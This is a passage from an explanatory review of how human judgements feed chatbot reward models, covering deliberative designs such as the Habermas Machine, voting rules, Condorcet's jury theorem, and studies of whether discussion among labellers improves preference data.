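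5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Members write to the machine rather than to one another, so they see each other's opinions through the statements it drafts.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which can produce a winner even when majorities form a cycle. It ranks one option above another if the strongest chain of majorities leading from the first to the second is stronger than any chain leading back. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. In the earlier example of 23 people, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15. A's only chain to B is the direct one, with a strength of 12. B's chain to A goes through C and has a strength of 13, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because its direct win has a strength of 13 and C's only chain back, through A, has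 a strength of 12. B therefore wins, as it did under ranked pairs.

Tessler and colleagues report that participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and approved of statements revised after criticism more than the originals. Groups were less divided on the issue afterwards, which suggests that some people changed their minds. The researchers found similar results with a demographically representative UK sample. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election, which counts predicted votes, did most to produce statements people endorsed.

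The main concern about this election is how it treats minorities. Tessler and colleagues found that the statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers after the opening round, but gave minorities more than their share after the criticisms. Chooi and colleagues point out that this is an average across the experiments and doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. Under the Schulze method, even a slight majority will override a minority.

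They propose a different standard, called the proportional veto core, which gives each group of voters a power to block statements in proportion to its size. A group T can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set S of the other possible statements:

share of possible statements in S > 1 − (T's share of the voters)

A group of 40 of the 100 people discussing meat can block a proposed statement if they all prefer more than 60% of the possible statements to it. A single person can block a statement only if they prefer more than 99% of the alternatives. Some statement always survives, at least if the rule allows a small margin of error. One way to find one is to have each voter in turn strike out an equal share of the statements, starting with those they like least.

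Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that drafts 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and interchangeable to voters and one insults a minority. If 51 of 100 people slightly prefer the insult, the Schulze method selects it. Under the proportional veto core, the other 49 can block it if they all prefer more than 51% of the statements to it, and they prefer 99%. The result depends on how common each kind of statement is among the drafts, so whoever trains the drafting model can strengthen or weaken a minority's veto. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, three of Chooi's co-authors, wanted copies to make no difference in their work on reward models, but here they treat the number of similar drafts as evidence of how mainstream a position is.

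In simulations where ChatGPT played different kinds of voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the new standard. An algorithm designed for the standard did better. Statements that a language model wrote as common ground also did well, but they did noticeably worse when the model was poorly matched to the population. No people took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether people would find the blocked statements unacceptable or the surviving ones easier to endorse.

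In the Habermas Machine, people's rankings train a mediator's reward model, not a chatbot's. A developer could connect the mediator to chatbot training by asking groups how a chatbot should discuss contested questions, then giving their final statements to an AI grader as principles. The table shows where each existing design combines people's judgements.

| Design | Who takes part | Do they talk to one another? | What they produce | Rule that combines it | What reaches the model |
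|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | No, but they vote on one another's statements | Statements and votes | Product of agreement rates in two opinion groups, with a cut-off | Principles, which an AI grader turns into labels |
| Moral graph | 500 US adults | No, each talks with a chatbot | Values cards and judgements of which is wiser | Votes between pairs of values | Nothing yet |
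| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No | Rankings and written reasons | Comparison with the Model Spec, then a decision by company staff | Changes to the Model Spec |
| CoVal | The same participants | No | Criteria rated from −10 to 10 | Weighted averages; the core version keeps up to four compatible criteria | Nothing yet; the scores serve as a diagnostic |
| Sortition-weighted RLHF | 145 panel members, or all 1,394 raters with weights | No | Preference labels | Sum of penalties, over the panel or weighted by chance of selection | The labels themselves |
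| Bakker and colleagues' system | 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups | No | Opinions and ratings of statements | Welfare formula applied to predicted agreement | Ratings, which train a reward model for group statements |
| Habermas Machine | Small groups | Only through the machine | Opinions, rankings and criticisms | Schulze method, on predicted rankings and then on real ones | Rankings, which train the mediator's reward model |

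## Whether discussion gives better feedback than separate labels

People never talked to one another in most of the designs just described, so the results can't show what discussion would have added. Whether discussion would have improved the feedback depends on what the feedback is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can play: extension, evidence and authority.

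Under the extension model, labellers apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They should answer as they think the developer would, and the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and preferred applicants whose labels matched their own.

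Under the evidence model, labels give the developer information it doesn't already have. This could be a fact, such as whether a response contains a false claim, or a community's opinion, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Under the authority model, labellers have some right to decide because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, and thinks they would have to be a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to accept.

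Coyne works out what each model implies for choosing, instructing and checking labellers. The models also have different implications for discussion.

| What the labels are for | What discussion could add | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Labellers pool what they know about the developer's wishes | Little, since the developer can overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | Labellers correct one another's mistakes | The independence of their errors |
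| Evidence about what people think | Little | The labellers' resemblance to the public |
| Authority | Labellers decide with more information and hear objections | Fairness, if a few people dominate |

The third row is easy to overlook. If a developer wants to know how many people find a response about meat preachy, a panel that has spent a weekend discussing the ethics of farming is a poor source, because the discussion has changed its members' views and no longer leaves them representative of the public. Their answers might show what the public would think after a similar weekend, which is more useful for deciding what a chatbot ought to do than for predicting how users will react.

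Coyne recommends splitting labelling into dimensions and choosing a model for each. For the two answers about meat, a developer could have people check the nutrition claims separately, survey the public about the tone, and ask a panel to discuss whether the chatbot should take a side. Coyne also warns against claiming to use one model while using another. If a developer praises a panel's authority but keeps overruling it, the panel may appear responsible for harm that is still mostly the developer's responsibility.

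### What independence is worth

The best-known argument for asking people separately comes from Condorcet, and it applies when the labels are evidence about a fact. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each of n people is right with probability p, which is above one half, and their mistakes are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a larger group is then more likely to have a correct majority, and that the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of people, it is

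P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Now suppose the raters discuss each question first, and each becomes right 80% of the time, but they always end up giving the same answer. The majority is then also right 80% of the time, so it is less reliable than before even though each rater has improved.

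Whether discussion helps depends on the number of raters. Three separate raters produce a correct majority 78% of the time and five do so 84% of the time, so this discussion would help a group of three and harm a group of five. When a developer can afford only one or two labels per pair, there is little independence between raters for discussion to reduce.

The benefit of discussion also depends on how often it makes people think alike. If discussion made each of the 11 raters right 80% of the time and their mistakes stayed independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the whole group adopts a single answer on some questions and its members judge independently on the rest. The majority then does better with discussion than without it as long as the group adopts a single answer on fewer than about 35% of questions.

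Separate raters can also make the same mistakes, for example if they have all read the same false claim online. On questions that mislead most people, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. If 11 independent raters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Discussion can help most on these questions, because one person who knows the answer may be able to explain it to the others.

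Separate labels let a developer use the level of agreement between labelers to judge which answers to trust. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), six crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, sorted users' comments into categories. When all six chose the same category, they matched the reference answer at least 84.72% of the time, and accuracy usually fell as fewer of them agreed. If the six had talked until they agreed, every answer would have been unanimous, and the developer could not have used agreement this way.

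### How much disagreement is about facts

The theorem doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, which seem to cause much of the disagreement over chatbot responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They found clear disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then examined samples of these disagreements and recorded one or more causes for each.

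| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref dataset | HelpSteer2 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

If one labeller prefers a 53-word answer about necklaces and another prefers a 356-word answer, both can be reporting their preferences accurately. Discussion would have no mistake to correct, although each labeller might learn why the other wants more or less detail. Discussion could help more when a prompt is unclear, because two labellers might discover that they had read it differently and then agree that the chatbot should have asked the user what they meant.

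Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every person's label instead of the majority's choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each labeller's judgement, as the creators of HelpSteer2 eventually did after first releasing only averages. A developer who organises discussions could follow this advice by recording each person's judgement before and after.

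### What crowdworkers gained by discussing labels

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which crowdworkers discussed their labels. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, paired workers who had given different answers and let them argue by text message until either ended the conversation. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The task's rules are easy to get wrong because a national official counts as having lived in the country, but a city official does not count as having lived in the city.

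On 23 difficult sentences, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. In a comparison group of 12 workers, who saw a written argument for the opposite answer and could then reconsider, accuracy rose by 6.8 points. On a second task, a word puzzle with about seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised another 12 workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Chen and colleagues read the conversations and judged that an argument had persuaded the worker in 79% of the cases where an answer changed on the first task and 55% on the second. Most of the other changes came from a better understanding of the rules or of what a word meant.

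These are large gains, but they do not show that discussion works better than voting. Chen and colleagues measured how often individual workers were right, whereas a developer with separate labels would normally take the majority answer. The discussions in the first task also took 225 seconds of worker time on average, including waiting for a partner, compared with 14 seconds for reconsidering alone. A developer could collect about 16 reconsidered answers in the time one discussion took.

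Every question in these experiments had a correct answer, so in the word puzzle the researchers could pay workers extra if their final answer was right. Researchers can't do the same for preferences about how a chatbot discusses meat, because they have no correct answer to check against. Paying labellers to agree would reward them for giving in.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a more subjective task, in which workers decided whether a text was sarcastic. Each group had three workers, one of whom disagreed with the other two. They exchanged comments in two rounds, held in separate hours, and then each picked a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' final choices until everyone had submitted. Workers with few disputes to discuss received extra labelling tasks, so they couldn't avoid work by guessing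 what most people would say.

Discussion could again make answers more accurate. But whether a group settled its dispute depended on how much its members disagreed at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. The "irresolvable" option would be valuable for preference labels too. Someone who still preferred the neutral answer about meat could report that the group really disagreed, without having to claim that the others had persuaded them.

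*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a way to keep some of the benefits of discussion without involving every labeller. Groups of four crowdworkers spent an hour discussing difficult cases, and the researchers turned the results into guidelines. Other workers then labelled cases separately using the guidelines. They rated how similar two words are or how toxic an online comment is, with 25 labellers for each version of each task. When the researchers chose between guidelines and extra context according to the kind of uncertainty in each case, disagreement on the most uncertain tenth of cases fell by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

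This arrangement costs much less than discussing every pair, and the labellers can't copy one another. Their mistakes still aren't fully independent, because an error in the guidelines would affect them all. Disagreement fell less for toxicity, where people's values probably matter more, than for word similarity.

### Discussion in the making of test data

Some teams already use discussion to settle labels for benchmarks, the test sets for comparing reward models. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge long research reports, annotators ranked the responses separately and then discussed any inconsistencies. If they still disagreed, the team discarded the example, reasoning that each response might have its own advantages. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs an answer key, but training data filtered this way would contain no examples of lasting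 disagreement, so the reward model would have to extrapolate to such cases from easier ones.

*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark about AI systems that operate computers, had three people independently judge each attempt at a task and write down their reasoning. A senior reviewer settled any disagreement, and the labelling and checking took about 800 hours. Because the annotators worked separately, the reviewer could compare reasons that nobody had adjusted to suit a group. But letting the reviewer decide depends on the reviewer having some claim to know better, which is more plausible for whether software completed its task than for whether a chatbot should criticise meat-eating.

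Agreement after people have seen one another's answers proves little by itself. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 trainee annotators labelled messages and then revised their labels after seeing the reference answers. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, but the paper warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement. Developers should be equally careful with a jury that reports 92% agreement after a day together.

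### Reflecting alone before settling a preference

People can also think harder about a judgement without talking to anyone. In an April 2026 study, Ye and colleagues built a "conceptual multiverse", a tree of the decisions that lead to different answers to a question. A language model generates the tree, and people can follow its branches to see what each answer assumes.

Ye and colleagues tested this on labelling with five computer science graduate students. Each student chose a controversial or risky request from the CoVal dataset, spent about ten minutes ranking four sample answers, and wrote down what an ideal answer would do and what it had to take into account. They then spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised what they had written.

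Two students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted a chatbot to answer a question about the popularity of skin-whitening products by first pointing out their harm, but afterwards preferred an answer that gave historical and commercial background and asked what the user wanted to explore. Two others still wanted the chatbot to refuse, but added a reason or an offer of help. The fifth kept the same ideal answer and added three considerations, including deferring to a medical professional.

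One student who still favoured refusal had considered a request to polish an essay praising European colonisation. The student came to think that polishing it would be acceptable for a class exercise, then realised that other users could claim the same purpose. An ordinary preference label would have been the same before and after this reasoning. A written reason can therefore give a developer useful information even when reflection doesn't change the choice.

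The study can't show that the tree caused the changes. Every student ranked the sample answers first and then spent more than three times as long using the tree, so the extra time alone might have had a similar effect. Three students reported more confidence afterwards and two reported less, one of them because the issue had become clearer. Ye and colleagues suggest that the markings could help train a model, but they did not train one.

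Language models could also simulate the discussion, which would cost less than convening a human group. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared such simulations with the joint labels of two experts who had first labelled cases separately. Even when the models started from the experts' original labels, their discussion reached the experts' joint decision only about half the time. Telling the models to play particular experts did not make them more accurate. Their labels also depended more on which model produced them than on which expert it was playing, so a panel of ten characters played by one model might contain much less independent judgement than it appears to.

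### Answers that change without discussion

A labeller who changes their mind after a discussion might have done so anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people change their moral choices without a discussion. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a different arrangement each time.

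Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed about 6–20% of the time on average. They changed more in cases where some facts favoured one patient and some the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Prediction error rates were 5–16% higher for the people who changed most than for those who changed least.

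Some participants seemed to take fewer facts into account over time, while others varied with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but choices alone don't always show the cause. Discussion could help because people usually explain themselves as they talk, though their explanations might still be poor guides to what changed their minds.

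Preferences between chatbot responses may be even less steady. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare responses that a chatbot had based partly on what it remembered about a user. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because they come from only ten people, but they suggest that a study comparing preferences before and after discussion needs a second group that answers twice without discussion. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake ordinary inconsistency for persuasion.

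### Four ways discussion can distort judgements

*Group polarisation.* People who already lean the same way often hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it. They mostly hear arguments for one side, and some may want to seem at least as committed as the rest of the group. Choosing groups at random doesn't fully prevent this. If 60% of a large population prefer the neutral answer about meat, about 23% of randomly chosen groups of 12 will contain at least nine people who do.

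Enríquez and colleagues also describe correlation neglect, in which people treat sources that share an origin as independent. If three group members repeat a point from the same video, listeners can count it as three pieces of evidence. The same loss of independence weakens a majority in Condorcet's theorem, but here it affects each listener's judgment before anyone votes.

Organisers can reply that balanced briefings and private final surveys make their forums different from the gatherings where people usually polarise. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which participants in such forums moved towards more moderate positions. Still, good arguments, polarisation or both could have turned American participants in the wearables forum further against glasses that automatically select what to record. An organiser could test which mattered more by giving the same question to groups with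 different starting majorities. Polarisation would be the more likely cause if each group moved further towards its own majority, while the arguments probably mattered more if all the groups moved in the same direction.

*Dominant speakers.* Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and that a few frequent contributors can take over an online discussion. Some platforms limit how often people can comment, or ask them to respond to others' views before adding their own. Schaekermann and colleagues had workers write under random names instead of speaking, partly because earlier research suggested that tone of voice can bias a group. These measures give people more equal chances to contribute. They can't make everyone equally persuasive, and that wouldn't be desirable if one person knows more about nutrition than the rest.

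*Steering by facilitators.* Moderating software can treat hundreds of groups more consistently than human facilitators could, but one biased prompt would push every group the same way. Organisers could check human facilitators for steering by assigning groups to them at random. If one facilitator's groups regularly moved towards neutrality and other groups did not, the organisers would have reason to look at what that person did. With software, they could vary the prompts between groups and make the same comparison.

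Separate labellers can be steered too. Coyne cites a large literature showing that small changes in wording can substantially affect people's answers. A labeller asked which response best fits company policy may choose differently from one asked to judge as a representative of the community. A developer writes such instructions with no group present to object, whereas a discussion may at least give people a chance to notice a slanted question.

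*AI summaries that leave out minorities.* When thousands of people contribute, nobody can read everything, so organisers may use language models to summarise the contributions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well the models do this. Three thousand Americans wrote opinions on ten public questions, 300 per question. Another 4,500 people each gave their own opinion and rated a summary. The researchers used these ratings to train a judge model, which then scored summaries by 18 language models.

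To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views. On tariffs, summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.02 on the question of how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap nearly disappeared when they picked opinions at random instead, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not explain it alone.

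A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. But the judge model produced these scores, and its scores for individual summaries correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The contributors also wrote their opinions separately, so the experiment tested the summarising of opinions rather than discussion. The problem would affect a developer who asked a model to summarise labellers' written reasons just as much as one who organised a forum. Organisers could reduce it by showing a draft summary to people with unusual views, as the Habermas Machine does in its rounds of criticism, or by publishing the original contributions beside the summary.

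### An experiment that would compare the two directly

No published experiment appears to have trained the same reward model on discussed labels and on separate ones. Chen and colleagues measured workers' accuracy, which doesn't show how discussion would affect a reward model's scores. A direct test would have to separate the effect of discussion from the effects of extra information and extra time. One way is to randomly assign people to four groups that all judge the same pairs of responses.

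| Group | Before labelling | What enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Ordinary instructions | Each person's label |
| Reflection | A balanced briefing and time alone to write down reasons | Each person's label |
| Discussion | The same briefing and the same total time, partly spent with four other people | Each person's private label afterwards |
| Consensus | The same briefing and discussion | One agreed label per pair, or none |

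The researchers would then train identical reward models that differed only in their labels. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of information and reflection, and comparing the reflection and discussion groups would show the effect of talking with other people. Comparing the last two groups would show whether having to agree helps or hurts. Everyone should also label some pairs before the briefing and again two weeks afterwards, to show whether discussion makes judgements steadier.

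Participants who talked together are not independent, so the experiment would need more of them than it might seem. If m people discuss in each group and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two members, the usual correction divides the number of participants by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.4, so 500 participants provide about as much information about average opinion as 357 people working separately. The researchers should also repeat the training with different groups of participants, because one unusual set of conversations could otherwise determine the result.

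A fair comparison must also account for cost. For the price of the discussions, separate labellers could judge many more pairs, and the researchers could train another reward model on this larger set. If that model did as well as the one trained on discussed labels, most developers who only want accuracy would have little reason to pay for discussion.

Choosing the test is harder than choosing the groups. For factual questions, the researchers could count how often each reward model prefers the correct response. For contested questions, they would need new labels from people who had not taken part, and they would have to decide whether those people should discuss the pairs before labelling them. That decision matters because each reward model would probably be better at predicting labels collected in the same way as its training labels.

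The researchers should therefore test every reward model on new labels of both kinds, those given separately and those given after discussion. If the model trained on discussion labels predicted both kinds better, discussion would have produced cleaner data. If each model did better only on its own kind, discussion would have changed which preferences the reward model learns. The developer would then have to decide whether the chatbot should follow people's first reactions or the views they reach after hearing one another.
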